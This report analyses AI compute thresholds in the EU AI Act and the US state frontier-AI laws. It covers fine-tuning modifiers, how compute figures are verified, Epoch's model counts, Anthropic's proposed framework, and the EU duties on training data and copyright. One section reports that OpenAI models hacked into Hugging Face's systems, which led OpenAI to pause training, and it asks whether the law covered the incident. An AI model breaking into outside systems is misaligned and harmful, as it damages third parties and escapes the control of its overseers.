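Ordinary training logs already hold the first two items, token counts and chip-hours. Engineers need token counts to resume a run after a fault, and anyone who rents chips receives a bill for the hours. Records of synthetic data are more likely to have gaps, because a team may generate the data months before the run, on other machines, and delete rejected samples without counting them. The duty requires such a developer to start logging the output of its data generators, while for other developers it only adds paperwork.

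Estimating training compute before pre-training should not delay the run, because the developer can do the arithmetic in an afternoon and does not have to wait for the Commission's approval.

California and New York do not require developers to publish or file a compute figure. The transparency reports their laws require cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer still has to know its total training compute to tell whether it must publish the report.

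### Modifying someone else's model

Most companies that train models start from one that someone else has released. The EU's guidelines call such a company a downstream modifier if it is separate from the original provider and does not act on its behalf. If every modifier became a provider, a firm that adjusted an open model to answer customer emails would have to document it as if it had built the model itself.

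The Commission's test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

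Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If a modifier cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one of its own thresholds. The modifier then compares the compute used for the modification with a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model.

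A firm that uses 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't become a provider, because it has used only 0.25% of the original compute and the threshold is a third, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuning would take about ten hours on the example run's chips. The firm still wouldn't become a provider if the original developer had kept its figure secret, because 10^23 is also far below the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

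Suppose a firm uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to modify a model trained with 2 × 10^24. That is 40% of the original compute, which exceeds the one-third threshold (6.7 × 10^23), so the firm becomes the provider of the modified model. The original compute counts towards the new model's total of 2.8 × 10^24, which is still below the systemic-risk threshold. The firm therefore has only the basic duties, which the Commission limits to the modification. It must document its changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A firm outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the firm kept records of its data, it can meet all these duties with paperwork.

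The fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. If the firm had used only 10^23 FLOP on the second model, that would have been 5% of the original compute, and the firm would have had no duties. But if it could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the same 10^23 would be three times the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22, and the firm would count as a provider. The original developer's secrecy can therefore create work for its customers. A modifier can often avoid this by estimating the original compute from the model's published size and a reasonable assumption about the training data.

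Modifying a systemic-risk model can add many more duties. A firm that used more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the 4 × 10^25 model would become the provider of a new systemic-risk model, with all the duties for that class. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effect of so large a change when it assessed the model's risks. A modified model can also enter the systemic-risk class if the original was below the threshold. For example, a firm that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24 would have used more than a third of the original compute, and the combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold.

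Few modifications passed the one-third threshold when the Commission wrote the guidelines, and it described the rule as mainly for the future. The rule is only an indicator, so cases near the threshold need individual judgement. Deciding who made a modification also requires judgement. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, for example, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

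### Modifiers under the state laws

American state law has no one-third rule, and the three statutes leave some doubt about whose compute to count. The doubt comes from the phrase about modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a firm uses 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune an open model that somebody else trained with 1.2 × 10^26. If the original run counts towards the firm's total, the firm has a frontier model. If only the firm's own compute counts, its total is far below the threshold. In the EU, the firm would have no provider duties, because it used less than a tenth of one percent of the original compute.

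An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare favours the first reading but objects to its consequences. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train its Qwen models, so neither the companies that fine-tune them nor regulators can tell whether the total passes 10^26. The article cites Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned the model for customer service.

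The definition of a frontier developer supports the second reading. California and New York define one as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A firm that adds 10^23 operations to another company's model has not itself used 10^26. This reading also fits the California Legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It seems the better reading, but no court has confirmed it.

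Lawmakers have tried to write clearer rules for modified models. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no such figure. An Illinois Senate amendment would have made an unaffiliated modifier a frontier developer if it met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The definition as passed omits that sentence, which in any case did not specify whether the compute used to train the original model counts.

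Lawyers agree on the simpler cases. Davis Wright Tremaine advises in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. Cooley recommends that companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models check whether the law covers them. Both worked EU cases fall outside the state laws on either reading because their combined totals are about 4 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^24.

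### Who checks the figure

Regulators rely on developers' own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had set up an independent technical way to check whether a reported total is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

The EU can at least request information from developers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, takes the first formal requests of August 2026 as a sign that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. A developer can answer such a request easily if it has the calculation on file. The AI Office can also compare the answer with the size of the model, the number of chips and the length of the run. If those details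 are accurate, the office should notice a compute figure that is wrong by a factor of five, but probably not a false one within the 30% margin.

Cloud companies have independent evidence of compute use because they record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable now. But they don't cover developers that own their chips, and no one combines the records of a customer that rents from several companies. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns such as power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in tests on one data set, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their training.

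Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but its designers built them for debugging, and an owner who wanted to falsify the total could access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms and another four years to get them into widespread use.

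A developer can forecast its total training compute, so it can plan a run to stay below a threshold, and the laws do not forbid training a smaller model. In the EU, the developer would then have to keep every later update within the same limit.

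## Which developers are above the thresholds

Most AI developers never train anything near 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, has identified 33 models from 12 companies that probably used at least that much, in a list that runs to mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the threshold.

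The EU's threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, covers far more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that at least 324 models were likely above it in May 2025.

### The companies on Epoch's list

| Developer | Models above 10^25 | Largest estimate that Epoch gives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
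| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (still in training) | High precision |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Mistral | 2 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Inflection | 2 | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | High precision |
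| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |

Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai were start-ups when they trained these models, and together they account for six of the 33. Inflection, an American company, announced that it used 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, exactly the EU's threshold. It said that the successor, Inflection-2.5, took 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch entered 10^25 for Inflection-2.5 anyway, because it beats Inflection-2 on a range of tests.

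The French company Mistral is the clearest European case. Epoch estimated the compute for Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, using the reported cost of training and a French cloud company's chip prices. If either input is off by a tenth, the model could be under the threshold. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is about twice the threshold, which leaves more room for error. Both models came out in 2024, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance if it keeps them on the EU market.

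Several developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trained models just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch also places Meta's Llama-3 70B and Yi Lightning, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, slightly below the threshold. Epoch believes another 22 models are below it but cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. Developers cannot avoid the duties above the threshold by publishing their weights, because the EU's exemption for free licences does not cover systemic-risk models.

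### How good the estimates are

Few developers publish a compute total, so Epoch has to estimate it. When it knows a model's size and the amount of training text, or the number of chips and the length of the run, it uses the same two formulas a developer would. It rates nine of its 33 estimates as high precision, mostly because it had such details.

For many of the others, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute expected for the model's score. It then takes the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch applied it to models whose compute it knew, with the true figures hidden. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2 the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, and for Qwen-2.5 72B it gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would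 have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

A curve fitted to older models also tends to overstate the compute a newer model used, because developers keep learning to get better scores from the same compute. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate the compute used for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores.

The number of models Epoch lists may also differ from the number that are regulated. Epoch does not list separate versions built on the same pre-trained base, and some models on its list may never have reached the EU or American markets. The first test under the state laws is whether a company has trained any frontier model. By Epoch's figures for mid-2025, one company certainly had, and a second may have.

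### The forecasts of 2025, and what followed

Both thresholds are fixed, while training runs have grown. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the 10^26 threshold, with a median of 81. When they wrote in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

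The forecast starts with all the compute available for AI, projected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigns 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release. It then divides that share among models of different sizes. In past data, each tenfold band of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band holds about the same number of models. As the largest training run grows, more of these bands lie above a fixed threshold, and each year adds more models above it than the year before.

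Epoch's own projection, from May 2025, used a different method and also showed the number of models above 10^26 rising, to about 10 by 2026, some 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gave 10 models and its aggressive scenario gave 80.

Epoch's forecast is for 2028, but there is already some evidence about the American threshold of 10^26. Anthropic, one of the few companies able to train at that scale, kept most of its 2026 models below it. If its rivals did much the same, the 2028 count is probably closer to Epoch's cautious estimate of 10 models than to its central estimate of 30, though this is a guess based on one company's behaviour. The evidence gives no reason to doubt the forecast for the European threshold of 10^25, since a model can be well below the American threshold and still far above the European one.

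A shortage of chips would not explain a low count. The source that Kumar and Manning weighted most heavily assumed that the stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If there was a mistake, it was more likely in the assumed split of that power between single large runs and experiments, customer use and post-training.

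Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It covered a steady 14 to 16 models a year. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Six models on Epoch's list have estimates above that, none of them from a start-up of Mistral's size. A moving threshold would exempt smaller developers automatically, but a developer couldn't tell whether the law applied to its own run without knowing the size of its competitors' largest run, which is usually secret.

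### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10^26 line

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. Many used far less, IT之家 reported. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, as one would expect if outsiders infer compute from test scores.

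Kaplan did not give totals for individual models, so his statement does not rule out a few very large runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had guessed from Anthropic's overall chip supply that it trained its Mythos model with around 10^27 FLOP, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That guess is consistent with Kaplan's statement.

Post-training is part of the explanation, and it has improved Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pre-training loss, yet score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores lower on the index (137 against 149). At 6.4 × 10^25 operations, GPT-4.5 is also the largest OpenAI model for which Epoch gives a figure. A law that counted only pre-training would have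 covered GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. The state laws also count reinforcement learning, but most of the 2026 Claude models apparently still stayed under the threshold.

Under laws with a 10^26 threshold, a company can be covered while some of its models are not. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that threshold, it is a frontier developer under California's law and must publish a safety framework, since its revenue is far above $500 million. But the framework and the report required at release apply only to its frontier models. The law does not require a report on a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is, though Anthropic may choose to publish one.

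Progress in algorithms also changes which models the law covers, without any vote. Suppose that reaching some level of ability took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and that developers need a third as many each year as the year before (the rate is invented). They would need 10^26 in 2025 and about 3 × 10^25 in 2026. A model with the same abilities would have been well above the law's threshold in 2024 and well below it in 2026.

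Avoiding the law by planning a smaller run also becomes easier. If a developer cuts a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations by a sixth, the law no longer applies, and a modest improvement in method could make up for the lost capability.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and all the models in question came from companies with an enormous supply of it. A 10^26 threshold may still identify the right companies, but it is worse at identifying the right models.

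### Did the line let the Hugging Face incident through?

OpenAI provides a test case for the 10^26 threshold. In September 2026 it wrote that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and data sets (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The California law did not cover the hacking, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

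One possible reason is that the models used 10^26 operations or fewer, in which case they were not frontier models and the law did not cover their behaviour. Only OpenAI knows the totals, and it would have to count them by the statute's rules.

But the law also has a requirement unrelated to compute. Loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other definitions require catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm materially more likely. A break-in at a start-up that injures nobody would probably fall outside these definitions even if training the model had taken 10^27 operations. So the case doesn't prove that 10^26 is too high, because a lower threshold alone might not have brought the incident under the law.

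In November, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report whose recommendations need legislation to take effect (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report recommends wider reporting of safety incidents, within 48 hours instead of 15 days (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Wider reporting would address the narrow definition of an incident, but it would not help with models below the compute threshold unless the Legislature also lowered the threshold.

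### The proposal to start at 10^25

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) recommends a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but would cover only developers above it that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies this would cover. Mistral is not on the list, although Epoch puts two of its models above 10^25 FLOP.

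David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so rules meant for advanced AI would also apply to developers of less capable systems. He also argued that this would give rich companies an advantage, because smaller ones could not absorb the costs.

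The hypothetical developers B, C and D from the earlier comparison, along with two new ones, E and F, show how the state laws and the framework differ. All five earn their revenue entirely from AI.

| Company | Training compute | Annual revenue | Yearly AI research spending | State laws | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 × 10^25 | $60 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |
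| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | $100 million | $400 million | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | $2 billion | Full duties | Covered |
| E | 4 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| F | 4 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered |

Company E, a rich developer that trains efficiently, is the one the framework is designed to cover. Company B, the kind of company Sacks worries about, is exempt. Company C would be better off than it is under the state laws, because it would have no duties at all.

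The objection is therefore wrong about who would pay in the first year under the framework as Anthropic wrote it. EconoTimes' report of his remarks does not mention the size condition. But the framework is only a recommendation to lawmakers, and B would be covered at once if a bill joined the compute and size tests with "or" instead of "and", or if negotiators dropped the size test.

The figure of 10^27 FLOP may be right for the largest training runs, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that some frontier models take less than a tenth of that. The 10^25 figure also does not correspond to the capability of an old model such as GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because a developer that used the same amount of compute today would get a far more capable system.

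### Whether the size condition would hold

Sacks's argument is stronger for growing firms. Suppose company B has revenue of $60 million. If its revenue triples every year, it passes $500 million in two years. Anthropic's framework has no phase-in, so all the duties would then apply at once: testing, risk reports twice a year, outside evaluators and a full security programme. B would be competing with firms perhaps a hundred times its size, which have had years to build departments for this work and can spread the same fixed costs over far more income. An investor who expects this might prefer to back an established firm, or B might prefer to sell itself to one.

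Adjusting the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation would do little to help. At 3% a year, it would rise to about $580 million after five years, while a successful AI company can multiply its revenue many times in that period. The $1 billion research test has no inflation adjustment, so it would slowly tighten in real terms. It would also cover company F, which has hardly any customers. F is hard to call small, since it spends $1.5 billion a year on research and can pay for an outside evaluation, though not from income.

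The revenue test also depends on which revenue counts. California's law counts all gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates, whatever its source, while Anthropic would count only revenue derived from AI. AI revenue is the fairer measure of the AI business of a company like Aramco, which earns nearly all its money from oil. But someone would have to decide how much of an advertising company's or cloud provider's income comes from AI, and companies near the threshold would have reason to argue that the share is small.

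Supporters of the condition can point to California, where lawmakers raised their own revenue threshold when they revisited it. A July 2025 analysis for the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded the addition of a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", which is almost exactly Sacks's worry. By September the figure was $500 million, according to a later analysis for the same committee. The September changes also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

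Anthropic prefers a more flexible approach, with a government agency reviewing the criteria at least once a year. The agency could raise the revenue threshold as the industry grows, which would answer much of the objection about growing firms, but it could also lower the threshold. Even with the procedural and judicial safeguards Anthropic asks for against overbroad discretion, a small developer deciding whether to train a larger model would have to plan around a threshold that might change within the year.

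For those who support the 10^25 threshold because capable models are dangerous, the size condition has the opposite fault: it exempts too much, since a small company can build a dangerous model. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by only six to seven months. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, one of the start-ups on Epoch's earlier list. If a closed model's hacking skills are serious enough to justify legally required testing, a company too small to be covered could release a model with similar skills half a year later.

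Anthropic accepts part of this point. It notes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold would cover the small company's dangerous model, but small developers would have to test for the capability before they knew whether the law applied to them. The size condition now spares them that testing.

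## Records of training data and copyright rules

Anthropic's framework would exempt small developers from every duty, but the EU's basic rules have no size condition. They apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, which normally means one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the authorities on request
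- inform firms that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which takes in the amendments of July 2026, still contains all four duties.

All four duties apply from the time the provider places the model on the EU market, for instance by selling access or uploading the weights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a clause that excludes research, testing and development before that point. A developer may therefore train a model before writing any of the documents. The duties still affect the training programme, because some of the facts to be documented are available only while the developer is collecting data.

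### Technical documentation

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) includes a form for this documentation, and the recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words. A company that signs the Code completes the documentation by the model's release, updates it when the model changes and keeps old versions until ten years after release.

The developer can write much of it after training, including the model's design, its intended uses and the reasons for the main choices. It has to record other facts at the time:

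- the number of tokens used for training and testing
- how it obtained and selected the data, including its rights to data from third parties
- the filters it applied, including any for illegal content and bias
- training time, in calendar days and chip-days
- training compute and energy use.

A small developer that rents its chips is most likely to lack data on energy use. If the cloud company withholds essential information, the developer can enter "N/A" and explain what is missing.

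The authorities see the documentation only if the AI Office requests it. The request must state its purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office then receives the amount of training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude.

### Information for firms that build on the model

A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model needs to know the model's limits. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that the model's provider must supply, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable uses and how it interacts with other hardware and software. The provider must also describe the types of training data it used, where the data came from and how it cleaned them.

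Nearly all of this repeats the technical documentation, so the provider can write it after training. Afterwards, under the Code, it must normally reply within 14 days if a customer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, although it may protect its trade secrets. A five-person team with hundreds of business customers could spend more time on these replies than on writing the original document.

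### What the copyright policy requires of a crawler

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. EU copyright law allows this copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if the developer has lawful access and the rights holder has not reserved its rights. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

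The Code's copyright chapter turns this into commitments about crawlers, whether the company runs them itself or hires someone to do it. The crawlers must:

- leave paywalls and other technical barriers in place
- skip websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers
- obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit
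- obey other suitable machine-readable reservations, such as metadata inside an image file, once standards bodies or rights holders have widely adopted them.

These commitments can force a developer to rearrange its data pipeline, the chain of programs that turns web pages into training text. A pipeline can no longer copy everything and filter it later, because a reservation of rights removes the permission to make the copy. If the pipeline also strips pages to plain text early on, it deletes any reservation in the metadata before anyone has checked for it.

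A developer that obeys robots.txt may still miss a valid reservation of rights. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that using robots.txt to reserve rights is controversial because it was not designed for that purpose. It governs visits to a website, whose owner often doesn't own the copyright in everything on it. The Code also lets rights holders reserve their rights in any other appropriate way, and following the Code does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reported that the Commission was consulting on the duty to respect reservations, so developers may have to update their crawlers as the list of recognised methods grows.

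Under the EU's GPAI Code alone, a developer has less to do if it only downloads data sets collected by others, because it has no crawler to change. Copyright law still applies to the downloaded text. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, an earlier draft would have required reasonable efforts to check the copyright compliance of such data sets, and the next draft reduced this to asking whether the crawlers had respected robots.txt. The final version of the copyright chapter contains neither commitment.

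After data collection, a signatory must also take proportionate technical measures to stop its model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and must give rights holders a contact for complaints. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter the output, but one that publishes the weights cannot enforce a filter, so it may have to act during training, for example by removing repeated copies of a text that the model might otherwise memorise.

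### The public summary

Every provider must use the Commission's template for the summary, whether or not it signed the Code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from all stages of training and sets a different level of detail for each source:

| Source | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | The name of each large one and a link to it, with a general description of the rest; "large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type |
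| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and the type of data |
| Other private data sets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Its own crawling | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and a list of the largest domains |
| User data | The products it came from and the type of data |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market; a description of any others |

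The provider must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If the provider later trains the model on data that requires changes to the summary, it must make them every six months, or sooner if they are significant.

### One data set from collection to summary

Suppose developer A from the earlier comparison, whose model took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, has 30 employees. Its model has 20 billion active parameters and trains on 4.2 trillion tokens. Public data sets supply 2.7 trillion, another model generates 0.3 trillion, and the company's crawler collects the remaining 1.2 trillion from January to March 2027. All the figures are invented.

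Before the crawl, the company publishes the crawler's name and rules so that website owners can respond. It starts with 500,000 domains. It removes 400 on the official lists of infringing sites, 60,000 whose robots.txt files block the crawler, and 9,600 behind paywalls or logins, which leaves 430,000.

For each page, the crawler stores the address, the date, the robots.txt instructions in force and the result of the metadata check. The company cannot reliably reconstruct these records later because website owners change their instructions.

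Next, the company removes duplicates, advertisements and illegal content, which leaves text from 300,000 domains. Each piece of text has to keep a label naming its domain, because the template requires a list of domains ranked by the amount of content. If the pipeline had mixed the text into large files without labels, the company would have to repeat the cleaning.

A large company would list the top 10% of domains, which is 30,000. Small and medium-sized enterprises under the EU's definition, broadly firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so Developer A lists 1,000. It also names each public data set larger than 81 billion tokens, which is 3% of 2.7 trillion.

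An employee can fill in the rest after training. The employee ticks the box for 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. The template also has a field for the measures taken to respect reservations, including measures taken by third parties that supplied data sets. Developer A therefore has to find out how the makers of its public data sets treated robots.txt, even though the Code's copyright chapter has no such commitment.

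Suppose a software fault made the crawler ignore robots.txt on 900 domains. If the company notices before pre-training, it can easily use the labels to find and delete the text. If it notices afterwards, the text has already influenced the weights. Repeating the run would take about two days on the 8,192 chips of the earlier example, or about a month on 512. The company could also try unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

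### How much each duty changes

| Duty | What to record during data collection and training | What can wait until later | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Token counts, sources, rights, filters, chip time and energy | Descriptions of the design, uses and reasons | Paperwork, or an added step for a developer without logs |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Nothing beyond the technical documentation | The document and replies to questions | Paperwork |
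| Copyright policy | Checks for barriers, infringing sites and reservations | The contact for complaints | Rebuilt part if the crawler or pipeline has to change, otherwise an added step |
| Public summary | Domain labels, crawl dates and the names of data sets | The completed template | Added step, or paperwork if the labels already exist |

None of the four duties sets the size, method or start date of a training run, so none reaches the fourth grade. The copyright policy comes closest, because it reduces the available text. In the example, 12% of the domains blocked the crawler. A developer can usually find other text, but it may be worse or cost money.

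### The exemption for open-source models

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can avoid the first two duties, which are mostly paperwork, and does not need a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, and these duties can change the data pipeline. They still apply because releasing the weights reveals little about the training data.

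The European Commission's guidelines set three conditions for the exemption. First, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to release modified versions under the same terms. It may also restrict dangerous uses, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A licence doesn't meet this condition if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users.

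The second condition is that the provider doesn't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. A provider fails this condition if commercial users have to pay, if the model works only with paid support, or if people can access it only through a website funded by subscriptions or advertising. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also normally counts as payment, unless the data is used only for the model's security. The provider may still sell optional support and offer premium versions alongside the free model.

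Third, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

An open-source provider loses the documentation exemption if its model enters the systemic-risk class, which can happen after release. A developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP that plans further training would be wise to keep the full documentation anyway, since it might have to produce records from a run that ended a year earlier.

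### Models from before August 2025 and retraining

The July 2026 amendments kept the 2 August 2027 deadline for models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. Many providers of these models collected training data before they knew what records they would have to keep or what copyright rules they would have to follow, so a strict reading of the copyright duty might have forced them to retrain.

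The guidelines address this directly, in the closest that any of these laws or their official guidance comes to answering whether a developer must change how it trains. Providers of these older models are "not required to conduct retraining or unlearning of models" in three situations:

- The action lies in the past: "where it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past".
- Records are missing: "where some of the information about the training data is not available".
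- Records are too hard to recover: where retrieving the information "would cause the provider disproportionate burden".

The provider must clearly disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its public summary. The template's explanatory notice has a similar rule for gaps in the summary, but that rule applies only if the provider has made its best efforts to fill them.

The first situation can be read in two ways. A broad reading covers all past training, since nobody can undo it, so hardly any provider would have to retrain. On a narrow reading, the passage would not protect a provider that could retrain because it still has its data and full records. The broad reading seems closer to the passage's purpose, because the surrounding paragraphs contain promises to help providers with old models, but the Court of Justice could disagree.

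The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a court that finds copyright infringement can still impose any remedy that copyright law allows.

Newer models get no such assurance, even if their training was already under way in August 2025. The guidelines invited developers who were already training such models to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. Neither Article 53 nor the Code's copyright chapter requires retraining, but developer A, with its faulty crawler, could not rely on that assurance. The AI Office can request corrective measures and fine a provider that does not comply, although it does not check each work in the training data.

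The August 2027 deadline covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, including the provider's later work on the same pre-trained base. A company that keeps improving a base from early 2025 therefore seems to have until 2027 to comply for the updated versions as well. A new large pre-training run would start a new lifecycle, and the duties would apply from release.

### Too thin or too costly?

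The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* argues that these rules still have gaps and that transparency should cover the parts of AI development that matter most in the real world, many of which are data practices. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) objects that the third draft of the Code toned down the copyright chapter and dealt mostly with crawled data.

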